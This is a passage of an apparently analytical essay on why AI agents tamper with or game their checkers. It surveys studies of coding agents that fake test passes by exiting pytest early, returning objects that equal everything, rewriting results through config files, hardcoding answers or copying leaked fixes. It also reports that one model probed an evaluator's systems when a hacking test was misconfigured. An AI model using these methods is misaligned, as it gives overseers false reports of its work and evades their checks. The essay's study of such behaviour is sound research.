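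A cap or a target range has the same limitation, because each applies a function f to the observed reward K_s(r). If K_s(r) is the same for every r, so is f(K_s(r)), and an agent that can choose its observed reward will choose an acceptable one.

A threshold does change how the shower compares with the alternatives. A maximizer chooses the shower because its reading of 1 beats the 0.7 from baking cakes. With a threshold of 0.6, both are acceptable, so the agent has to choose between them on other grounds, such as which is closer. A modest threshold can therefore remove a reason to tamper. With a threshold of 0.8, only the shower passes, just as only the edits to the timing script pass when the threshold is a tenth of a second.

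The fake diamond example is similar. The grid contains only one real diamond, so an agent that wants as many as possible has to fake the rest. An agent that needs only one can push the real diamond into the goal area in just a few steps, but a fake diamond would also meet the requirement.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a condition under which manipulation beats honest work for a maximizer. They assume that the agent can always take a manipulating action that gives the maximum reward of 1, and that honest work gives an average reward of at most w, which is less than 1. Choosing manipulation over honest work at any step then gains the agent at least 1 − w, however much it values future rewards. With a pass-fail reward, w is the highest probability of passing honestly. If the honest fix to the sales program has a 90% chance of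 passing, tampering is better by at least 0.1 for a maximizer, but a satisficer that needs only an 80% chance would accept either plan. If the fix is certain to pass, the guaranteed advantage disappears.

Africa and Ting also trained two small language models with full control over the checker's output. Each model graded its own answers, and the grades became its reward. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries was about 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward instead, quality was about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since models also overrated their summaries when the grades had no effect on reward, though by less. Inflated grades also didn't always mean poor answers, since Mistral-7B inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

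These were small models, and they could tamper just by writing down a high number. A coding agent has to find the script and work out what to change, so we can't infer from the experiment how often it would tamper. The experiment does show that when a model is rewarded for a grade it controls, training can produce inflated grades without anyone asking for them.

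## Telling a changed check from a weak check or a leaked answer

Africa and Ting's models could write their own grades. But an agent can also pass without doing the task or changing the checker, for example by making the sales program instantly print yesterday's report.

In a weak-check exploit, the agent passes an unaltered checker with work that doesn't achieve the intended outcome. Deleting the comparison in the timing script is tampering, because it changes the checker. A leak is an answer or grading detail that the agent can read but was not meant to use. Suppose the company set the task to measure how well the agent speeds up programs, and a colleague's finished version is still in a backup folder. An agent that copies that version has used a leak.

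Researchers classify these cases differently. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, sort them into "solution contamination" (roughly, leaked answers) and "grader gaming", which covers both weak-check exploits and tampering. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) separates tampering from work tailored to the visible checks. That separation is better for analyzing thresholds, because a harder test can stop weak-check exploits but not tampering.

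### Passing tests without building the program

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The smallest needs about 1,500 lines of code and the largest, an operating system kernel, about 110,000. Each task comes with a written specification and a set of visible tests that the agent can run as often as it likes. These check features one at a time. A second set, the held-out tests, combines the same features as a real user would, without adding any requirement that isn't in the specification. The agent never sees this set. The benchmark's measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

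Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

A program that does everything in the specification passes both sets, so its gap is zero.

In the most extreme case, the task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure that managed the run kept the table because it compared only visible scores.

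Codex didn't alter any tests, and it was allowed to see the ones it memorized, so this was neither tampering nor a leak.

Such deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gaps had a more ordinary cause. In a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its parts didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, and they found larger gaps in weaker models. They still call Δ the "reward hacking gap", which seems too broad. They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built for a different set of tests, under human supervision. Its gap was 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. A large gap shows that the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but the agent may simply have failed to build something better.

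### Looking up the answer

In June 2026 Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, published its own audit of agents working on SWE-bench Pro, a collection of bugs from public software projects. Developers have since fixed these bugs, so the answers are often online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that in 63% of its successful runs, Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

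An AI auditor made these classifications. It read 731 runs without seeing which had passed. In 57% of them the agent had found the fix on the web, and in 9% it had searched the project's stored history for later changes that fixed the bug. (SWE-bench has since removed future changes from the copies it supplies.)

Cursor then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Based on the 63% figure, runs that retrieved a fix would account for about 55 of Opus's original 87.1 points, but its score fell by only 14.1, so the model could apparently have fixed most of those bugs without looking up the answer. Jain also notes that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that agents cheated more when told to keep working without stopping.

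Unlike a lookup table, a copied fix repairs the bug. For a company that only wants working software, that is a legitimate pass, and the plan belongs to both O and V. Copying becomes a problem when the task-giver wants to measure the agent's ability, because the score then includes skill at finding answers. A leak can also make a weak check easier to exploit. One agent in the audit obtained the hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they checked for into its code.

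### Taking over the test run

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, study three kinds of tampering with pytest, a common program for running Python tests. Pytest executes the submitted code itself, and it also loads certain files that come with the submission. This gives an agent several ways to interfere:

- It can end the run early. The submitted code shuts down pytest with the signal that normally means success, before pytest has recorded any failures.
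- It can return an object that equals everything. A test usually checks whether the returned value equals the expected one, but Python lets programmers define what equality means for a new kind of object. The agent defines it so that every comparison comes out true.
- It can rewrite the results. The agent includes a configuration file that pytest loads automatically, with instructions to report failed tests as passed.

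All of these are tampering because the agent's code takes over part of the checker, even though it doesn't change the test file, which the harness adds after the agent has written its submission. The object that equals everything counts because it makes the result of the checker's comparison independent of the expected answer. It is the least obvious case, since a submission is supposed to return a value.

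Hu and colleagues also built a stricter evaluator. It uses the same test inputs and expected answers, but it runs the solution in a separate process and calls the required function directly. It converts the result to text before comparing it, so the result can't redefine equality. If the code exits early, there is no result and the solution fails. The evaluator also never loads the configuration file.

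A submission counts as a confirmed hack only if it contains one of the three mechanisms, passes under pytest, and fails the stricter evaluator. All three conditions are needed because a submission might contain a suspicious command that never runs, and the stricter evaluator might reject a solution for an unrelated reason.

### How well detectors work

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways to detect reward hacking. The researchers gave agents 154 difficult programming problems, each in a folder with a test script and a file of test cases that the agent could edit. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Nine problems had faulty tests, which either rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. A person reviewed each submission that a detector flagged.

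| Detector | What it missed | What it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Three partial solutions that happened to pass every test | Four honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked an unusual case |
| A model judge (GPT-5) | Two submissions written to match an incorrect test | Three submissions, two of which only adjusted the format of correct answers |
| Detection of edited test files | Hardcoded answers, which don't require an edit | Several cases in which Gemini deleted the test script after passing |

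Held-out tests also can't detect an agent that hardcodes answers so badly that it fails the visible tests, which happened three times. The judge did best overall and had no known misses on problems with sound tests. But the 308 submissions included only 12 confirmed cases, and nobody checked every unflagged submission.

The judge saw only the problem and the final solution. Gomez (2026) points out in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* that a judge with this information can't tell whether the agent edited the tests. It might notice an early exit in the solution, but it wouldn't notice a separate configuration file. EvilGenie's edit detection watches two files, so it would miss all three mechanisms that Hu and colleagues describe. Held-out tests would miss them too if pytest ran those tests the same way.

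### Why harder tests don't stop tampering

Suppose a faulty program gives the wrong answer for a fraction q of possible inputs. If the agent can't predict the test inputs, and the harness draws n of them at random, the program passes them all with probability

(1 − q)^n

A program that is wrong on a tenth of inputs has a 35% chance of passing ten independently drawn random tests and about a 0.5% chance of passing fifty. Requiring the program to pass more tests therefore makes a weak-check exploit less likely to succeed. But if the submission makes pytest report every failure as a pass, it passes with probability 1, however many tests there are and however demanding each one is.

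Better tests don't always fix a weak check. When Zhao and colleagues expanded the visible set with tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. The researchers suggest that more tests help an agent that could write a better program but lacks the feedback to do so, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard for the agent.

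Protecting the test run, by contrast, can stop tampering but doesn't expose hardcoded answers. Hu and colleagues' stricter evaluator blocked the three kinds of tampering, but some of the Qwen models they trained still passed it, mainly by hardcoding test answers. Running the same tests in isolation didn't catch those submissions because they returned the expected values.

Leaks need a separate defense. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran a scripted attacker on machine-learning training tasks, where it tried to change the scoring code and to read test data it wasn't supposed to use. Scoring the work with a protected copy of the code stopped all the tampering but none of the leaks, and blocking access to the data did the reverse. Using both defenses stopped every attack.

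Instructions may also reduce some kinds of cheating more than others. Gomez gave eight recent models the nine EvilGenie problems that have faulty tests. A written policy against both hardcoding and editing tests reduced hardcoding from 50 of 360 runs to 12 of 360, but reduced edits to the test files only from 35 to 23. Two Gemini models made most of the edits, so this difference may not hold for models in general.

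The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that the agent passed in 60% of all the training runs it examined. The pass rate was 72% in runs where the agent retrieved a solution, 52% where it fitted its code to the visible tests, and 41% where it tampered with the evaluation harness. The team had already made these environments harder to exploit, which may be why tampering worked so poorly. The agent may also have tampered more on tasks it was already failing.

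### Hard cases

Some of the faulty tests in EvilGenie accept only one of several correct answers. An agent that edits such a test to accept them all passes by changing the checker, but the changed checker measures the outcome better, so this isn't tampering by the definition used here. Gabor and colleagues think such an edit could reasonably count as benign or even desirable. They make a similar point about ImpossibleBench, a benchmark with deliberately wrong or contradictory tests, where many of the reported hacks corrected a wrong test despite instructions not to edit it.

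Gomez counts every edit to the test files as reward hacking, because a rule about actions is easy to state in advance and doesn't depend on a later judgment about correctness. In the main experiment, agents edited the tests in 95 runs. In 70 of these, the solution was correct according to independent checks, and in 10, a wrong solution passed because of the edit. The other 15 either failed anyway or were impossible to judge. Counting all 95 as reward hacking would exaggerate how often agents used edits to pass off bad work. But a correct solution doesn't prove that the edit was a fair correction, and the agents disclosed the edit in only 3 of the 95 submissions. Someone who saw only the verdict would not have known that the tests had changed.

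*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small coding model, offers a rule for telling a corrected test from a weakened one. The rule checks whether the known correct fix would pass the agent's new version of the test. If a fix properly changes what a function returns, a test that expects the old result has to change too. If the new test also accepts results that the correct fix would rule out, the agent has weakened it. This rule works well when a reference fix exists, but outside benchmarks there usually isn't one.

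A skip marker stops the test program from running a particular test. Adding one to a relevant test is tampering even if every line of the test stays the same, because the checker no longer examines that part of the work. Kim and colleagues count adding skip markers to a project's existing tests as reward hacking, but not adding them to temporary tests the agent wrote. They also distinguish whether a behavior occurred from whether it could have affected the score. If the harness restores the original tests before grading, a skip marker added to them has no effect, and the agent has only attempted to tamper. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes failed attempts of this kind on SWE-bench Verified.

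Edits to other files that the tests load are harder to classify. The clock helper in the timing example is clearly part of the checker. A test-configuration file usually is too, but Kim and colleagues count a change to one only if it affects which tests run or how they check results, not if it just makes the output more detailed. Some files are part of both the checker and the work. Django, a web framework, includes testing tools in its product, so an honest fix may require editing a file that Django's tests depend on.

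In one of NIST's cases, the model o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail. An assertion is a line that stops a program when some condition is false. The model passed by disabling the assertion instead of fixing the bug. The assertion was part of the program the model was supposed to repair, and the tests that graded the repair were unchanged. The case is better described as a weak-check exploit than as tampering, since a test for the underlying fault could have caught it.

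Human graders are also part of the checker. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing without making its answers more correct. An agent exploits a weak check when a grader reads its real work and accepts a bad argument for it, and a more careful grader might have noticed the flaw. If the agent instead supplies a forged test log, it has tampered with what the grader receives, and reading the log more carefully may not help. A false pass can influence reviewers in much the same way. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, most of the AI reviewers approved more hacked submissions when they could see that pytest had reported a pass.

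An agent might also persuade the grader to lower the standard. This is tampering if the new standard no longer reflects what the task-giver wanted. But the agent may be right that the old standard was a mistake, just as it may be right that a test is wrong. The verdict alone won't show whether the change was tampering or a correction.

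## Why changing the check is often the cheapest way to pass

Premise 3 is that some alteration of the checker takes less effort than an honest pass. Whether this is true depends partly on the threshold, because a stricter limit makes an honest pass harder without making tampering harder. Cutting the sales report from 10 seconds to 5 might take one small change to the program, while cutting it to 1 second might take a complete rewrite. Deleting the comparison in the timing script takes the same effort whatever the limit is.

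### Where tampering becomes cheaper

Let H(t) be the cost of an honest pass at threshold t, and let M be the cost of finding and making the alteration. Suppose that someone catches the agent with probability p, and that it then pays a penalty F. On average, tampering is cheaper when

M + pF < H(t)

The threshold t appears only on the right-hand side.

In an invented example, honest work takes 2 hours to meet a 5-second limit, 8 hours to meet a 2-second limit and 40 hours to meet a 1-second limit. Editing the script takes 15 minutes, but a 50% chance of a 20-hour penalty adds an average of 10 hours.

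| Time limit | Honest work | Editing the script, no penalty | Editing the script, even chance of a 20-hour penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2 hours | 0.25 hours | 10.25 hours |
| 2 seconds | 8 hours | 0.25 hours | 10.25 hours |
| 1 second | 40 hours | 0.25 hours | 10.25 hours |

Without a penalty, editing the script takes less time than honest work at all three limits. With the penalty counted as added hours, honest work takes less time at 5 and 2 seconds. Somewhere between 2 seconds and 1, honest work starts to take more than 10.25 hours, and editing becomes the faster option. A company that tightened the limit from 2 seconds to 1 to get a faster report would get an edited script instead.

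Better detection alone wouldn't fix this. Even if the company caught every edit, tampering would take 20.25 hours including the penalty, about half the time honest work takes at the 1-second limit. With an even chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 79.5 hours for tampering to take longer than honest work on average.

A common penalty is having to do the job properly after all. F is then H(t), so the penalty grows as the threshold gets stricter, but it is a weak deterrent. Honest work takes less effort on average only if p is greater than 1 − M/H(t), which is 87.5% at the 5-second limit and about 99.4% at the 1-second limit.

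The hours in this comparison stand for whatever makes an agent less likely to choose a plan, such as the number of steps it needs or the risk that it fails. A language model doesn't actually add them up. The comparison fits weak-check exploits less well, because some of them stop working as the threshold gets stricter. Leaving half the customers out of the sales report might cut its run time to 5 seconds, but not to 1.

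### What happens when honest work gets harder

In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Kunvar Thaman separately varied the effort required for honest work and for exploits. The benchmark's four families of tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing datasets from scattered files. Each family has six steps, which agents could do separately or in chains where later steps need the results of earlier ones. The agents worked in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) without internet access, and their instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring.

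A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the answers to check whether each task was done correctly. Separate rules searched the logs for exploits, so a run could be both correct and exploitative. In one log-searching task, the honest route takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a file of the grader's precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task honestly.

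Exploit rates across 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rates cover six categories: leaks, tampering, skipping or faking required steps, exploiting a lax output format, tailoring work to visible checks, and disrupting the evaluation. The tampering category includes edits to scoring scripts, replaced functions and changes to protected files. Faking a step can also count as tampering, as this report uses the term, if the agent forges a record that the checker relies on, but more often it looks like exploiting a weak check. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, noticed that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with made-up accuracy figures.

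Tampering made up 19% of the exploits, compared with 31% for skipped or faked steps and 24% for leaks, though it was o3's most common type of exploit. So the benchmark is mostly evidence about low-effort unintended routes in general, including tampering.

Each step also has a harder variant. Thaman increased the amount of data by two to ten times, added decoys and hidden checks, and tightened the limits on time and memory. The openings for exploits stayed the same. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones. Exploit rates rose for every model:

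| Model | Standard variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
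| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

A rise of one or two points could be chance in the two models that started at zero, but a rise in all 13 models is very unlikely to be. Comparing H with M predicts this rise, since H went up while M stayed roughly the same. But the hard variants changed several things at once, not just the limits. The rates also combine all six categories, so they don't show how much tampering itself increased.

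Uncertainty about passing may have a similar effect to extra work. In chains of tasks, exploit rates were low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, and jumped at five. The fifth step is the first in each family that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that agents turn to shortcuts when they can no longer check their own work. When an honest attempt might fail, passing that way takes more work on average, because the agent may have to try more than once.

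### What happens when exploits get harder

Thaman then made four changes to make the environment harder to exploit, including protecting the grader better and reducing the number of readable files. Together they cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The most effective single change cut it only to 3.8%, presumably because agents could still exploit the weaknesses that the other changes addressed.

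Task success barely changed after hardening, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. It should have fallen further if the agents had needed exploits to get correct results. Some of the runs with exploits had probably failed the recomputed checks anyway. In others, the agents could evidently have done the work honestly but took a shortcut, as o3 did with the file of answers.

The benchmark also compares two models on the same tasks, with the same openings. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training data, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four task families. Among the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, those that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher exploit rates.

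The comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because the two DeepSeek models differ in all of their later training. It does show that the effort an exploit takes depends on the agent as well as the files. R1-Zero may have been better at noticing openings, which lowers M. It may also have been more willing to use them, which concerns premise 1, that the agent accepts whatever yields a pass. We can't separate these explanations using exploit rates alone.

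### When there is no honest pass

In the extreme case, the threshold is so strict that no honest plan can meet it. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes an experiment much like the timing example, in which agents had to write a Python function that sorts lists of up to 10,000 numbers within a time limit. They could edit the test files, including the limit. The experimenters tightened the limit in stages to 0.1 milliseconds, which no honest Python program could meet.

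Each of four models did 12 runs with a feasible time limit and 12 with an impossible one. None cheated when the limit was feasible. When it was impossible, GPT-5 mini cheated in all 12 runs, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10 each, and Llama 4 Maverick in 2. Some raised the time limit. Gemini sometimes replaced the clock function so that it reported shorter times. Others exploited the checker without changing it, for example by working out which lists the tests would use and storing the sorted versions.

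The prompts encouraged this by telling agents to consider all possibilities, and two thirds of the prompts also threatened agents with restrictions or replacement if they failed. The experiment also can't show where the crossover lies, because honest work went from very easy (Python has a built-in sorting function) to impossible, with no stage where it was hard but possible.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, studied impossible tasks on a larger scale. They had a language model change the tests for programming tasks from two existing benchmarks to contradict the written descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers for the same input. They instructed agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An agent could pass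 only by violating these instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheated.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve large software projects, and 54% of the conflicting version of those tasks. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which are short programming puzzles. Agents also had more tools in the SWE-bench tasks, so task size may not explain the gap.

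The agents cheated by editing the tests, returning objects that compare as equal to anything, tracking earlier calls so that identical calls could return different results, or writing special cases for the tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. Special cases aren't tampering, and neither are edits that only corrected a wrong test. The 76% therefore measures how often agents disobeyed instructions in order to pass, and the rate of tampering must be lower.

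An agent with an impossible task can also admit failure. Zhong and colleagues made this easier by letting agents submit a short message that asked for human help and ended the run. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. By contrast, allowing several submissions with feedback about failed tests raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. A comparison of honest and dishonest passes should therefore also include the option to stop. A strict threshold pushes agents harder toward exploits when they have no acceptable way to stop without passing.

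Passing the MirrorCode benchmark honestly is possible but takes an enormous amount of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed the benchmark with METR. Agents have to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, though they can run the original and read its documentation. The 25 programs include interpreters and bioinformatics tools, and some attempts last up to seven days. A task counts as solved only if the rebuilt program passes all of its hundreds or thousands of tests.

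According to Rogero, METR found in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on tasks in an early version of MirrorCode. It used elaborate methods to steal the grading criteria from the testing software. The figure counts attempts to use a leak, whether or not they succeeded. Still, 80% is a very high rate for tasks that can be solved honestly. It would be more informative alongside the same model's rate on small programs in the same environment.

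Epoch AI's current version scores the work in a separate sandbox and hides about a third of the tests. When the developers told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

### A capped reward and a cheap reset

Capping the reward limits what an exploit can earn, which might make the exploit less attractive. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, with more for getting there quickly.

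Metoyer added a second reward for satisfying three artificial needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, creeps up over time and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The sum of the squares of the three numbers, D, measures how needy the agent is, so D starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step the agent receives the amount by which D has fallen, or loses the amount by which it has risen. Over an episode of T steps, everything in the middle cancels out:

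(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75

The agent can never collect more than 0.75 of this reward. The reward resembles a threshold in that the agent has nothing more to gain once all the needs are at zero.

In half of the comparison, Metoyer also gave the agent an action that instantly reset all three needs to zero, which tampers with the reward function's input. The agent learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second grid world, all 20 runs succeeded without the reset action and none did with it.

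The agents would have earned more reward by also solving the task. An agent that never reaches the goal gets no task reward, so its total can't exceed 0.75, and the agents trained with the reset action earned only about 0.7. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of DoorKey and found that, on every one, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the reset once or twice and also reaching the goal. The incentives were therefore good enough, since the best policy under this reward tampers briefly and still solves the task, but the learning algorithm failed to find that policy.

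Metoyer offers an explanation that the experiments didn't test. An untrained agent acts almost at random, so it presses the reset often enough to collect nearly the whole 0.75 without learning anything. The frequent small rewards from pressing may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The trained policies did remain close to random, which fits this explanation.

Charging for the reset solved the problem. In one of the DoorKey set-ups, Metoyer tried several prices per press:

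| Cost per press | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

On a simplified grid, Metoyer calculated that the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for using it reaches about 0.011. The recovery occurred at a penalty somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, a range that includes this value. Metoyer had wrongly predicted that most runs would keep tampering and fail at a penalty of 0.1.

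The experiment used tiny environments and one learning algorithm, and a capped bonus differs from a pass-fail check. But it does undermine an argument for caps. A cap limits how much an agent can gain by tampering, and here it left the task as the better choice, yet training still settled on something worse. The inequality M + pF < H(t) applies to an agent that compares both routes. A learner that discovers tampering early may never get good enough at the task to compare them.

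### Why most runs don't cheat

The most obvious objection to this argument about effort is that agents usually do the work. The average exploit rate in the Reward Hacking Benchmark was 6.5% even before hardening. If tampering accounted for 19% of those cases, it occurred in just over 1% of runs. Exploits were often much shorter than honest solutions, so agents that simply took the easiest route to a pass should have used them far more often.

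I think the objection is right about what premise 3 can establish.

An easy way to change the check matters only if the agent would accept a pass obtained that way, which is premise 1. Many models apparently rule out most exploits most of the time.

Instructions can change how often models cheat. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by replacing a prompt that asked it to pass all the tests with one that told it to stop and report any flawed ones. With the stricter prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. In METR tests from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, requests did not lower the rate of reward hacking, which was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

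A threatened penalty may work better. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, o3 reward hacked in all 10 runs on a task that involved speeding up model training. Clearer instructions didn't help, but a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification reduced the number to 3 out of 10. This looks like an increase in pF, though the warning may also have made it clearer that cheating was unwelcome. The evidence is weak because each prompt was run only ten times.

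Many models can have the problem even when rates are low. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat in tests of hacking ability, where models have to find a hidden piece of text without breaking the rules. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The monitor that detected these attempts may have missed others.

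A low rate of tampering can also matter a lot when honest passes are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at a task during training and tampers successfully in 10 of them. At a lax threshold it also passes honestly 500 times, so tampering accounts for about 2% of the passes that training reinforces. If a strict threshold cuts the honest passes to 5, tampering accounts for two thirds of all passes, even though the agent tampers no more often.

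### The effort of finding an exploit

Another objection is that the timing example's estimate of a quarter of an hour is too low. Editing one line is quick, but an agent first has to find the right line and understand what it does. In a large or well-protected system, that could take longer than the honest work, which would make premise 3 false.

M already includes that search, but in many environments it is short. Atinafu and Cohen also ran ordinary agents on their machine-learning tasks, with the scoring code in the agent's folder. The agents used small or modest models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, and were prompted only to improve the score. In half of the runs, the agents tried to change the scoring code. Tampering evidently doesn't require a very capable model when the checker is among the files the agent is already editing.

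An agent may also need to find an exploit only once. If the search takes 30 hours but the exploit works on 100 similar tasks, the search averages 18 minutes per task. Training can have a similar effect, because a model that has learned an exploit doesn't have to rediscover it in each new attempt.

A long search can still be worthwhile if there is nothing else to try. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test, which made it impossible for any model to solve. One model then wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert.

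### Whether more capable agents tamper more

A more capable agent should find honest work easier, which lowers H, and exploits easier, which lowers M. Comparing H and M therefore isn't enough to predict whether tampering becomes more common as models improve. The evidence is also mixed. AISI found no clear trend with capability. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero points out that Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests in stronger models, whereas METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

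Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, propose a reason to expect a change at some level of capability. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, and the evaluation measures only some of them. They prove that an agent whose behavior depends partly on the evaluation will put too little effort into the unmeasured aspects. For example, a coding agent might work on speed and neglect readability. In this part of the argument, the evaluation stays fixed.

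Wang and Huang then conjecture that above some capability level, the agent also starts putting effort into weakening the evaluation. The argument rests on diminishing returns. When an agent has little effort to spend, each bit improves the measured work a lot, so it does best to put all of it there. When it has plenty, more effort on the work improves it little, and the agent may gain more by weakening the evaluation. They also conjecture that the person relying on the agent could then be worse off with a more capable one. They haven't proved either conjecture. The argument for the first depends on how quickly the gains from manipulation grow, and they haven't shown that the agent's better option changes only once as capability increases.

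Wang and Huang use "weakening the evaluation" to mean producing work that is harder to assess, such as a program too complicated for a reviewer to follow. They explicitly exclude editing the evaluator's code. Their conjecture is therefore more relevant to weak checks and human graders than to the timing script, and the small models that edited their scoring code are not evidence against it.

Their reasoning also changes if the reward is a pass-fail verdict. In their model, better measured work always earns more, so the agent always has a use for spare effort. With a threshold, an agent that can pass easily and reliably gains nothing more from better work or a weaker evaluation. A threshold could therefore remove the motive they describe, as long as it stays well within what the agent can do honestly. But if developers raise it each time their agents improve, H(t) may never fall far enough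 for honest work to take less effort than weakening the evaluation.

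## Choosing at random among the plans that pass

Premise 4 is that the agent favors plans that take little effort or are easy to find. An agent that picks at random among the passing plans has no such preference, so its chance of tampering is just the share of those plans that involve tampering. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples. In the timing example, the safety of a random pick depends on how many good plans pass the threshold.

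### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor turned this idea into a design for an agent, the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over some ordinary range of plans, which might give each plan the probability that a human would carry it out. The quantilizer ranks these plans by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

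*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. It also offers a partial answer to Armstrong's worry that satisficers could become maximizers. Building a maximizer may be a good way to reach a threshold, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do so if that plan is very improbable under the base distribution.

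The main guarantee follows from how the quantilizer assigns probabilities. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets it out as a short lemma. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution. The plans in the top fraction have a combined probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. Plans outside the top fraction get zero. No plan therefore ends up with a probability above D(a)/q. Adding this up over every plan that involves a certain event, such as tampering, gives

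P(event under the quantilizer) ≤ p/q

where p is the event's probability in the base distribution. If 0.1% of ordinary plans tamper, a 0.1-quantilizer tampers at most 1% of the time.

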